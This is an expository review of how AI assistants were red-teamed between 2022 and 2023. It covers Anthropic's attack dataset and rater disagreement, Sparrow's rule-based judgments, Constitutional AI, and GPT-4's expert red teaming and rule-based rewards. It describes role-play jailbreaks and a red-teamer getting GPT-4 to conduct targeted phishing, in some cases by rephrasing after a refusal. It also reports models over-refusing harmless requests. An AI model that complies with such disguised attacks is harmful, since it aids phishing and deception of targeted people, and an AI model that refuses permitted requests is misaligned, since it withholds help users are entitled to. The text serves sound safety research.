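Anthropic's own staff found informally that they could get harmful output from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, but the published data contains no role-play attacks of this type. The staff had no special tools for this, yet none of the 324 crowdworkers had tried it. The reward model therefore had no examples of these attacks to learn from, and the study's success rates don't show how the models would respond to them.

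More specific instructions might have produced more varied dialogues. *STAR* (2024) describes a method that tells each attacker which rule to break and, in some cases, which demographic group to target. Its developers plotted their dialogues and Anthropic's on a map that places similar texts close together, and judged by eye that theirs were more spread out. A wider spread of topics doesn't guarantee a wider range of attack methods, however. Ganguli and colleagues had already suggested combining open-ended attacks with a list of harms to cover.

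### What counts as a successful attack?

To check whether other people agreed with the attackers' ratings, Anthropic took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model and had three reviewers from Upwork rate each one on the same scale. Anthropic let the reviewers preview and skip upsetting conversations and surveyed them about their well-being. In 49 responses from 15 people, the average rating for "upset" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4.

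Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. For the attacker and the three reviewers together, it was 0.32 on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and all others as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. They called this "poor to fair agreement".

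If raters call 35% of attacks successful, two raters choosing at random at that rate would agree 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agree on about 77% of attacks and disagree on nearly one in four. A difference of a few percentage points between two models could therefore be due to who did the rating, unless the same people rated both.

The increase after excluding the attacker suggests that attackers judged their own work somewhat differently than onlookers did. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted whether crowdworkers had the expertise to tell a working set of dangerous instructions from a useless one.

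Automated evaluators have not settled what counts as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated evaluators used in such papers on the same answers from two of Meta's Llama models. For 1,040 answers to one kind of automated attack, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model.

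All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of those answers, rejecting 918 as failed attacks and accepting 10 as successful. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human had labeled as successes. One evaluator's results made Llama 2 look more vulnerable than Llama 3, and another's made it look less vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference between the two models. Wan assigned all the human labels herself, so they are useful for comparison but not definitive.

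Wan and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to two separate questions: whether the model did what the request asked, and whether the result could cause harm. In Anthropic's data, for example, workers made 916 attempts to get private information, and the assistant sometimes replied with a made-up address. It had complied, but the address was of no use to a stalker. Anthropic had asked only whether the assistant said "something bad", so one rater could reasonably rate such a reply 4 and another 0.

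The success rate also depends on the cutoff. On a scale from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. The difference is proportionally smaller for Anthropic's attacks. About 35% were successful according to the workers' reports, but Harandizadeh and colleagues found that only 23% had the top rating.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. The first condition rules out comparing Anthropic's 35% with the 5.6% failure rate that Xu and colleagues reported for their safest system. Xu's figure is how often a single reply to a fixed dialogue was unsafe, while Anthropic's is how often a live attacker, with two answers to choose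 from at each turn, felt successful at the end of a conversation. Comparisons within Anthropic's study meet this condition better, because Anthropic gave workers the same instructions and assigned them to models at random. The scaling claim is weak on the second condition, because its only support is a score that the RLHF models had been trained to raise.

### What Anthropic released, and why

Anthropic's public hh-rlhf repository contains two kinds of data that people often confuse. One is the set of comparisons from Bai and colleagues, stored as pairs of texts marked "chosen" and "rejected".

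The second is the set of 38,961 attack transcripts. Each comes with the worker's rating and description of the attack, the harmlessness score, the model's type and size, and an anonymous number for the worker, which lets developers split the data by attacker for a fair test. But for each turn, a transcript contains only the answer the worker picked for being more harmful, with no alternative to compare it with. Training an assistant to imitate the transcripts would teach it the behavior that Anthropic wanted to remove.

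In the accompanying datasheet, Anthropic limits use of the transcripts to research and to building classifiers that detect harm. It warns against using them to train more harmful models and against treating them as a complete list of harms or attacks. Anthropic did not release the reward model that produced the scores, so outsiders can't score new conversations the same way. Harandizadeh and colleagues had to train their own model to approximate the original.

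Ganguli and colleagues published their reasons for and against the release. They wanted to encourage developers to share red-teaming findings, and thought other researchers could use the attacks to build classifiers, study automated red teaming and understand how attacks work. There was a precedent in Xu and colleagues' smaller dataset, which people had found useful. They also argued that few academic groups could afford to collect such data. Anthropic had paid the crowdworkers at least $60,000, and engineering and computing brought the total cost to at least ten times that.

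Ganguli and colleagues noted several risks of releasing the data. Someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model, a current concern because an independent researcher had released a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum that June. The attacks might expose weaknesses in deployed systems, upset readers, or contain personal information that the filter had missed. People might also publicize the worst examples and embarrass the company. Ganguli and colleagues observed that this last risk gives most organizations strong incentives to keep such findings private.

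Anthropic's researchers consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, who generally favored release. The researchers still felt that they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum for it.

### Later audits of the comparisons

The comparisons became widely used. By late 2024, Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on them, and Meta drew on Anthropic's data for Llama 2-Chat. The auditors surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cited Bai and colleagues and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data as a general benchmark for learning from human preferences, or cited the work as background. Whether the winning answer to an attack is a good one hardly matters for such a benchmark, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants a safe assistant.

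The auditors' main finding, using a fairly generous standard, was that few of the winning answers to attacks were acceptable. They read 400 conversations to develop their categories and did not dispute the workers' ideas of harm.

The auditors' training experiments show how confused answers can be mistaken for safe ones. After training on the full data, the small GPT-2 model used "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness data alone. Many of these outputs were apologies for not understanding the question. The auditors think this probably comes from the many winning answers in which the assistant was confused.

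In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched the same data for features that predict which answer wins. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recognizable features, and estimated how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant. Going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 percentage points, and expressing uncertainty or deflecting also lowered it.

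The second result may differ from the audit, which found many confused answers among the winning responses, because Movva and colleagues analyzed the helpfulness and red-team comparisons together, and about 73% of that data is about helpfulness. People dislike a confused answer when they want a recipe, but may prefer one when the only alternative is racist. Both preferences can be present in one dataset, and a reward model trained on all of it has to learn when each applies.

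Other researchers have tried to estimate how many of the labels are wrong. *RLTHF* (early 2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels and finding that its predictions contradicted 25% of them. Reversing those labels led to better models, which suggests that more of the reversals were corrections than mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of 39%. Both figures cover the helpfulness comparisons as well as the attacks, so neither shows how reliable the red-team labels are.

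A third attempt shows why such estimates differ. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of Anthropic's 8,552 test comparisons. The auditors flagged the 450 most suspicious and gave them to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, which judged 191 to be mislabeled. When the auditors gave the same pairs to two more models, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Anthropic's reviewers had disagreed in much the same way four years earlier about whether attacks had succeeded.

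Some of the disagreement may come from people who have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human ratings. Removing the raters with the most inconsistent answers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The same check would be valuable for Anthropic's comparisons, given how few people wrote most of the attacks. Outsiders can't run it, because the published comparisons contain only pairs of texts and don't show which worker made each choice.

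## Written rules added to human attacks: Sparrow and Constitutional AI, late 2022

Anthropic had let its attackers decide what counted as harm, and its reviewers often disagreed with them about whether an attack had worked. In late 2022, two projects used written standards instead. DeepMind, a sister company of Google, asked each attacker to make its chatbot Sparrow break a single rule, and had people judge whether Sparrow had broken it. Anthropic reused its earlier attacks and had a language model use written principles to compare the chatbot's responses.

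### One rule per attack

Sparrow is a version of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, that can search the web for evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) sets out 23 rules for it. Some forbid threats, insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice. Others require Sparrow to stay on topic and not to repeat itself or pretend to be human.

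DeepMind paid participants to do two kinds of task. In the first, they talked with Sparrow and picked the best of several possible answers. DeepMind used these choices to train an ordinary reward model. In the second, each participant received one rule and tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it. The second task produced 14,576 dialogues, an average of about 630 per rule.

Suppose a participant is given the rule against pretending to be human. He asks whether Sparrow's knees ache when it rains, Sparrow says they do, and he marks the rule as broken. The reply isn't offensive, and someone picking the friendlier of two answers might well have chosen it. If the participant had been asked only whether the reply was harmful, he would probably have said no.

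Assigning rules also gave DeepMind some control over what people attacked, but only for problems the rules already covered. Glaese and colleagues recorded 19 novel harms outside those rules.

### From judgments to a reward

DeepMind used the participants' judgments to train a second model, which it called a rule-conditional reward model. Its input is a dialogue and the text of one rule, and its output is the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all the rules. For the conversation about knees, it should give a high probability for the rule about human identity and a low one for the rule about insults. An ordinary reward model gives one score to the whole answer, so a friendly tone can make up for a false claim to have knees.

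Glaese and colleagues compared a classifier that used specific rules with one that used a general rule against harm. They measured how often each classifier rated a random dialogue with a violation as more likely to break a rule than a random dialogue without one. Guessing would score 0.5. The general classifier scored 0.77 and the one with specific rules scored 0.85, which is about a third fewer ranking errors.

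For reinforcement learning, DeepMind added the two kinds of score together:

total reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

The rule score rises as the estimated chance of a violation falls. A flat refusal rarely breaks a rule, but the preference score rewards the assistant for finding a better answer. Because the two scores are added, an answer that breaks a rule can still win if its preference score is high enough. The finished Sparrow also used rejection sampling, drawing eight responses and using both reward models to choose among them.

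The training prompts included questions from an online forum, participants' conversations with earlier versions of Sparrow, conversations those versions had generated, and attacks written by a language model. DeepMind kept collecting attacks as it retrained Sparrow, so people writing later attacks faced a chatbot that had already learned from earlier ones. Anthropic had collected almost none of its April red-team comparisons that way.

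### An 8% violation rate

Participants who tried to make the trained Sparrow model break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. According to *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), DeepMind's announcement of Sparrow, the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the original model's rate at 20%, or two and a half times Sparrow's. The original model was Chinchilla with a prompt that described a respectful, polite assistant, so the improvement reflects all of Sparrow's training, including the preference data.

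The test used live attackers, but it covered only the first 18 of the 23 rules, and participants used the same method of attack as when DeepMind collected training data. The 8% figure is also an average, so results for individual rules may differ widely, and training brought no improvement on some rules.

The 8% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 35% either, because Sparrow's attackers had to break one particular rule.

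It is also unclear how many people the 8% represents. Glaese and colleagues mention pilots with 20 and 100 UK raters, and 533 well-being surveys, but don't give the total number of participants.

Some problems don't show up when dialogues are judged one at a time. Calling a nurse "she" once hardly breaks the rule against stereotypes, but a chatbot that does so in nearly every conversation about nurses is biased. On Winogender, a test of how models link occupations with gender, Sparrow did slightly worse than Chinchilla. *Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot* reports scores of 0.10 for Sparrow and 0.06 for Chinchilla, where 1 means that every answer reinforces a stereotype and 0 means that the answers are balanced. Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that Sparrow could follow the rules and still show such biases.

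DeepMind called the rules preliminary and noted that Sparrow worked only in English. It never released this version to the public. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher on the project, told VentureBeat that Sparrow had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He also said that outside experts and members of the public would have to join DeepMind's researchers in deciding on the rules.

### Old attacks, new answers

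For *Constitutional AI*, published that December, Anthropic stopped using human judgments of harm in training. People still supplied the judgments of helpfulness, and Anthropic kept the attacks its workers had already written. It then had a language model write many more:

| Prompts | Written by people | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks used in both stages of training | 42,496 | 140,335 |
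| Further attacks, reinforcement learning only | 0 | 491,142 |
| Helpfulness prompts used in both stages | 135,296 | 0 |
| Further helpfulness prompts, reinforcement learning only | 0 | 474,300 |

People therefore wrote 23% of the attacks in the first stage and 6% of those in reinforcement learning. Anthropic got the rest by showing a model a few examples and having it write more. If the examples were human attacks, as seems likely, many of the model's attacks were probably variations on the same themes.

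The first stage produces better answers to these attacks. Suppose a man asks for a convincing fake injury to get out of helping a friend move house. Anthropic starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which suggests a bad back and advises him to groan when he sits down. Anthropic then gives the same assistant a written instruction to identify anything harmful or unethical in its answer, and it writes that the answer encourages lying to a friend. Given another instruction to rewrite the answer, the assistant suggests that he admit he can't face the stairs and offer to bring lunch.

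Anthropic did this four times for each attack, each time picking one of 16 pairs of instructions at random. It then took a language model with no previous assistant training and fine-tuned it on all four rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The training data left out the critiques, so in this example the request was followed directly by the honest suggestion about the stairs.

This addressed the shortage of good answers in the April data because the assistant now wrote them itself, even for attacks taken from the middle of a conversation that had already gone wrong.

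The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. One objected that a sensible answer about shoplifting might be too intense for young children, though one of the 16 instructions did ask about suitability for children. The rewritten answers were still usually less harmful than the originals, and most of the improvement came in the first rewrite. When Anthropic's researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a better answer, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

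### Comparisons labeled by a model

In the second stage, the newly trained assistant gives two answers to each attack. For the man with the imaginary bad back, one might be the suggestion about lunch and the other a lecture on the importance of friendship. Anthropic gives both to another language model, the feedback model, as a multiple-choice question with one of 16 principles for choosing between them. Under one principle, the model should choose the less harmful answer but avoid preachy ones, which would count against the lecture.

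Anthropic used the feedback model's probabilities as labels, instead of simply recording which answer it preferred. If the feedback model gives the first answer a probability p, the reward model's loss is:

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's. The loss is smallest when Δ = log(p / (1 − p)), which is a gap of about 1.4 points when p is 80% and about 4.6 when p is 99%. If the label only named a winner, p would be 1, and a wider gap would always reduce the loss, however close the two answers were. Anthropic's researchers found that probabilities worked much better than labels that only named a winner.

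The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing between two responses. This usually led it to assign nearly all the probability to one response, and assistants trained on the resulting labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap between the two responses' scores to at most about 0.4 points.

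The feedback model labeled 182,831 comparisons in this way, one for each attack from the first stage. Anthropic trained a reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before. People had written some of the attacks, but only the feedback model compared the answers for harm.

To check whether a model could do this job, the researchers wrote or collected 438 pairs of answers and chose the better answer in each. Language models that reasoned step by step were nearly as accurate as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that larger models would match it.

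### Less harmful and less evasive

For comparison, Anthropic used human labels to train two RLHF assistants of the earlier kinds, one for helpfulness alone and one for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers compared the assistants in pairs, as in April. They found the assistants trained with both constitutional stages significantly less harmful than either RLHF assistant, with little loss of helpfulness. The constitutional assistant trained with only the first stage was less helpful than both RLHF assistants and more harmful than the one trained on harmlessness data.

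Anthropic had also changed its instructions to the judges, which makes the result weaker evidence for AI labels. The new instructions told judges to prefer an answer that explained itself over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The RLHF assistant had learned harmlessness from the old judgments, which often rewarded evasiveness, so it now lost points for being evasive. Anthropic's researchers thought the change also explained why the RLHF assistant's lead over the helpful-only assistant had shrunk since April.

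Anthropic did not test whether the model's labels were better than human ones, which would have required collecting new human labels under the new instructions and training another assistant on them. The experiment does show that a language model's labels were good enough to train a less harmful assistant, with much less human work.

The constitutional assistant was less evasive than the RLHF assistant in the published answers. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the RLHF assistant replied that it could not respond. The constitutional assistant recommended any career she was passionate about and gave examples from engineering to business. Anthropic's researchers described the constitutional assistant as "virtually never evasive".

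However, too much training gave the assistant a new set of stock phrases. It scolded people who asked hostile questions, or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage harsh replies. This seemed to help, though they judged it only by reading the answers.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using about 5,000 synthetic examples, and had mixed results. The success rate of attacks from a standard set fell from 71% to 42%, but the helpfulness score also fell, by 9.8%. The model partly collapsed, copying the strings of repeated emojis that ended many of the final rewritten answers in its training data. Anyone who read a few of those answers would have noticed the emojis. Anthropic's researchers had warned in 2022 that reducing the need for human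 feedback would make it easier to deploy systems that people had not properly observed.

### Rules for people and principles for models

DeepMind could report how often its Sparrow chatbot failed because people could judge whether a single dialogue broke a given rule. Most of Anthropic's principles are instead used to choose the better of two answers, which doesn't produce a failure rate. Anthropic did train a model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. It used this model to score 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked attacks, and the constitutional assistants' scores improved during training. But Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the ratings behind the scale might not be well calibrated, and they did not report a violation rate.

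Anthropic can change a principle easily by editing the sentence and having the feedback model relabel every comparison, whereas DeepMind would need people to try to make Sparrow break a new rule and judge whether it did. OpenAI later took an approach between these two with GPT-4, using a model to grade answers against a written rubric and citing Sparrow as a precedent.

Anthropic also argued that a short list of principles makes the aims of training easier to understand than tens of thousands of private labels. This is only partly true of the 2022 list. Under many of its principles, the feedback model had to choose the less "harmful" or more "ethical" answer, with neither word defined. Much of the job of defining harm therefore passed from crowdworkers to the model, and a reader can't tell from the list how it would treat a borderline case.

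Anthropic said it had chosen its research principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and it wrote a different set for Claude, its public assistant. Claude's May 2023 constitution, reproduced in *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic’s Claude Is Built?*, took some principles from Sparrow's rules. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document explaining how Claude should behave and why. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude still critiques and revises its own answers during training, now using this document.

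### Attacks that neither project tried

Neither project held back a type of attack from training and then tested the finished assistant on it. DeepMind could have left out all attacks on one rule, or all attacks that used role-play, and measured the violation rate on those alone. Anthropic's judges wrote new conversations, but Anthropic says these were similar to the training conversations. It also kept its 64 test attacks out of training but does not describe them as a new type.

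A principle might still help with an unfamiliar attack, because it describes what is wrong with an answer regardless of how someone obtained it. "Don't encourage lying to a friend" applies both to a plain request and to one disguised as a scene from a play. But the principles were used only during training, when the feedback model labeled answers or the assistant revised them. The finished assistant answers without them, so whether it responds well to the disguised request depends on what it learned from other requests.

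Anthropic's researchers listed robustness as an unsolved problem. They hoped that a less evasive assistant could be trained on far more automated attacks without learning to refuse everything. Anthropic's April 2023 policy summary of *Constitutional AI* claimed only that the method "could" increase resistance to red-teaming, and added that it was no substitute for testing before release.

Later results from Anthropic suggest that safety training added little protection against determined attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compares several defenses on a random sample of prompts from red-teamers:

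| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with harmlessness training | about 14% |
| The same, with a classifier screening prompts | 2% |
| The same, with classifiers screening prompts and answers | 0.5% |

The classifiers were separate models trained from a written constitution, so here the written rules, used as a filter, helped much more than harmlessness training inside the assistant. The models were much newer than the 2022 assistants, and the red-teamers had presumably written many of the prompts to get around harmlessness training. Even the model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer only 16% of the time, which left little room for training to make a difference.

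## GPT-4: expert red teaming and rule-based reward models, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, after about six months of safety work. Anthropic had relied mostly on crowdworkers to attack its assistants, but OpenAI recruited specialists. During training, OpenAI also had a GPT-4 classifier grade the assistant's answers against written rubrics. OpenAI related this approach to DeepMind's work on Sparrow. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives the fullest account of the model's risks and the steps taken to reduce them, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) adds some details.

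### Who attacked GPT-4

GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month. More than 50 took part, and the system card lists 41 people by name in its acknowledgments. The experts' fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, trust and safety, law, economics, education, healthcare, human-computer interaction, fairness and AI alignment. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) lists the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behavior among the red-teaming priorities for GPT-4.

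Ganguli and colleagues had doubted that crowdworkers could tell working instructions for something dangerous from useless ones, but specialists can. In tests on weapons, OpenAI's red-teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy, though its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. These results describe the information the model can provide, not how easily someone can get past a refusal.

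OpenAI acknowledged several biases in its choice of red teamers. It had selected them for their research or experience in an area of risk, which favored people with advanced degrees or careers in industry. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought these biases had probably affected how the red teamers interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its recruiting had favored the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. Recruiting by subject has another limitation, since an expert on nuclear materials may know very little about tricking a chatbot.

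The experts worked with early versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, rather than the original language model, which they found hard to use. One of these versions, which OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, had minimal safety measures. The experts later received versions with unfinished safety measures. OpenAI's own staff tested the launch version on March 10, four days before the release.

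Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off between red teaming an early model and a later one. Testing an early model shows what the system can do before anyone restrains it and may reveal unexpected risks, but the findings can be out of date once safety training begins. Testing a later model shows which attacks get past the safety training. Anthropic had collected nearly all its red-team comparisons from an early model. OpenAI collected attacks on both early and later models but did not report how many came from each.

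### From a finding to training data

The experts' findings helped OpenAI decide which automated evaluations to build. Each evaluation was a set of prompts meant to draw out one kind of forbidden content, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm. Classifiers and people checked the answers, and OpenAI used the results to compare versions of the model during training. According to Ahmad and colleagues, red-teamers' prompts can be a starting point for such an evaluation, and OpenAI used this method for GPT-4.

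The experts' findings also led OpenAI to collect more training data. For instance, after an early version of GPT-4 answered a request about making a dangerous chemical, OpenAI gathered data to improve refusals in that area. OpenAI published the request with the launch version's refusal. The refusal shows that OpenAI fixed a known failure, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles requests the experts never made.

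Finally, OpenAI added some of the red-teamers' prompts to the set it used for training with rubrics. The main source for this set was messages that customers had sent to OpenAI's products and agreed to share. OpenAI sorted these messages into categories using its moderation classifier, GPT-4 and human reviewers, then added the red-teamers' prompts along with others written by models or taken from internal and public datasets.

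A prompt used this way includes none of the expert's judgment. Suppose a toxicologist asks how to make a certain poison and sees that the model's answer would work apart from one mistake. Only her question goes into the training set. The model writes a new answer, and the rubric determines the reward. This matters little when the model should refuse, because a grader can recognize a refusal without knowing any chemistry. It matters more when the best response is a partial answer, such as advice on storing pesticides safely that leaves out how to combine them.

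OpenAI thus used the red-teamers' prompts both in training and as seeds for tests. A valid test requires keeping training and test prompts separate, and OpenAI did not explain in the system card how it did this.

OpenAI also had attacks from the users of a public product, which Anthropic and DeepMind had lacked for their research assistants. Users had been trying to jailbreak ChatGPT since the day it was released in November 2022. OpenAI used data from earlier models to make GPT-4 less vulnerable to jailbreaks, but it did not report how much of that data came from attacks.

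### What the red-teamers reported

For *OpenAI's red team*, published in the Financial Times, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the experts. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour. If 50 people worked those hours at that rate, OpenAI bought 500 to 2,000 hours of testing for $50,000 to $200,000. Anthropic had paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000 and received nearly 39,000 attacks. OpenAI may have spent a similar sum, but it was paying mainly for expert knowledge and could hardly have collected as many attacks.

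Lauren Kahn, who studies the military uses of AI, was surprised by how detailed GPT-4's early answers about cyberattacks were, but she and other security testers told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer over time. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language, thought OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job at getting rid of overt toxicity". He tried to get the model to recommend conversion therapy to him, sometimes while playing a character, and it kept resisting.

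Paul Röttger, who later led the work on XSTest, tested GPT-4 for hateful and violent content. He told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that he reported harmful answers and that the model refused the same prompts when he tried them again later. His retests confirm that OpenAI acted on his reports, but they measured robustness only to prompts that OpenAI had already seen.

Murgia reports that Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher who tested the model in English and Farsi, still found overt stereotypes about marginalized groups in later versions. The model also made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only tester in Africa, found prejudiced answers too. OpenAI had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from an American point of view, and it warned that it had not tested them robustly in other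 languages.

The most critical account is Nathan Labenz's essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, published in November 2023 during the crisis over the company's leadership. Labenz, who ran a video-editing startup, says he tested GPT-4 for two months, unpaid, at 80 hours a week. By his account, there were only about 30 participants, half of them were engaged, most had little skill in writing prompts, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. The version he first used was "purely helpful" and tried to satisfy any request, however harmful. Late in the project, OpenAI provided a safety version that it expected to refuse all unsafe categories of request, but this version failed one of his bluntest tests.

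OpenAI removed Labenz from the project after learning that he had discussed it with people outside the company, including a member of its board, so he missed the last months of safety training. He had reason to be angry with OpenAI, though he supported GPT-4's release and praised much of the company's later work. His count of participants may be lower because the project was at an early stage.

Before the launch, Labenz had used role-play to get GPT-4 to conduct a targeted phishing attack, in which the attacker deceives a particular person into giving up information. He says the same prompt worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023, which refused the original prompt but did the same thing when he asked more subtly. Röttger had made mostly direct requests, so both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI had fixed the model's responses to direct requests more thoroughly than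 its responses to disguised ones. But Sap's experience with characters is evidence against this explanation, and three people's recollections aren't enough to settle the question.

The GPT-4 red-teamers tried role-play, which was missing from Anthropic's published attacks. OpenAI later set up a standing group of experts, described in its *Red Teaming Network*, to replace one-off recruitment before major releases. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, Aviv Ovadya, another red-teamer, argued that fixing the model alone would not be enough and that testers should also look for ways to protect the institutions it might damage.

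### How a rubric becomes a reward

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with the RLHF method that Ouyang and colleagues had described, but found that this left the model "quite brittle". The instructions to labelers had not covered every case, and the model sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests. In one published example, it refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes.

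To correct such mistakes, OpenAI used rule-based reward models (RBRMs). An RBRM is a language model that grades an answer against a written rubric and so supplies an extra reward during training. For GPT-4, the grader was GPT-4 itself, working from instructions without any examples. It received the assistant's answer, the rubric and, optionally, the user's prompt. It then placed the answer in one of the rubric's classes. OpenAI gives a simple rubric with four:

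- (a) a refusal in the desired style
- (b) a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- (c) an answer containing disallowed content
- (d) a safe answer that is not a refusal

The reward for each class depends on the request. Suppose one man asks how to read his ex-girlfriend's messages without her knowledge, and another asks how to tell whether someone is secretly reading his own. OpenAI wants the model to refuse the first man and help the second. The table uses invented numbers to show how the rewards might add up. In each sum, the first number is the ordinary reward model's score and the second is the reward for the class the RBRM chose.

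| Class of answer | Reading her messages | Protecting his own |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Short, plain refusal | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 |
| (b) Rambling refusal | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| (c) Instructions for spying | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 1.1 − 2 = −0.9 |
| (d) Safe, useful answer | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 1.4 + 1 = 2.4 |

The ordinary reward model gives its highest score, 1.5, to the spying instructions because it has learned to score helpful answers highly. Adding the RBRM's reward makes the short refusal the highest-scoring response to the first man. For the second man, the useful answer already had the highest score, and the RBRM increases its lead. The RBRM would matter more in his case if the ordinary reward model were overcautious. Even if that model gave 1.6 to any refusal of a request that mentioned reading messages in secret, the refusal's total would be 0.6, compared with 2.4 for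 the useful answer.

The extra reward has to be large enough to change which response scores higher. If all the RBRM's rewards in the table were a quarter as large, the spying instructions would score 1.0 and the short refusal only 0.45. OpenAI therefore calculated the weights it considered optimal for overriding the reward model's unwanted preferences. It also rewrote some of the reward model's training data that conflicted with the rubrics.

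PPO can only reinforce answers that the assistant produces, so the rubric cannot reward short, plain refusals if the assistant never writes them. OpenAI therefore added synthetic examples of the desired refusals to the supervised fine-tuning data, so that the assistant would produce some when reinforcement learning began.

Leaving the user's prompt out of the grading may help against jailbreaks, because a prompt designed to confuse the assistant can't confuse a grader that isn't given it. Instructions for spying also look much the same however someone obtained them. But some answers are harmful only in context, as Dinan and colleagues had found. OpenAI did not report how often it included the prompt.

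### What a good refusal looks like

One rubric that OpenAI published in the card has 18 options, compared with four in the four-class example. The first option describes a refusal that contains only an apology and a statement that the assistant cannot comply, with no reasons and no mention of safety, the law or OpenAI's policies.

Anthropic had been aiming for nearly the opposite, a model that acts like a "hostage negotiator". In the invented table, class (d) includes a negotiator's answer to the first man, which might suggest that he talk to his ex-girlfriend or accept that the relationship is over. That answer scores 0.9, less than the short refusal. The result depends on the table's assumption that class (d) earns no extra reward for harmful requests. OpenAI did not disclose what reward it actually gave.

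A grader can identify short refusals reliably, and they don't lecture the user, but they give a person with a bad idea no reason to reconsider it. OpenAI's training did not always produce them. In one published example, a user asked for jokes for a roast of a man who is Muslim and uses a wheelchair. The early model wrote insults about both. The launch version explained that it could not joke about religion or disability, then offered to help with friendlier jokes. OpenAI listed this response among the launch model's limitations, noting that assuming something is offensive can itself be offensive.

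The longer rubric also required the grader to give its chosen letter before explaining the choice. A language model writes text in order, so the explanation cannot have affected the letter, though it could still help an engineer find mistakes.

### Near misses and attempts to get past refusals

An assistant that learns to refuse requests about secretly reading someone's messages might also refuse harmless questions that contain many of the same words. To teach it the difference, OpenAI had its models rewrite disallowed requests into prompts that were "maximally similar" but did not ask for disallowed content. It then used rule-based reward models to make sure that the assistant did not refuse these prompts.

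Rewriting each attack into a similar harmless request addresses a weakness in Anthropic's comparisons, where certain words appeared more often in attacks than in harmless requests. When both versions share those words, the words no longer predict whether the assistant should refuse. But if a rewritten prompt still asks for something harmful, training will reward the assistant for providing it. OpenAI does not mention having people check the rewritten prompts, and it did not publish the rate of false refusals on them.

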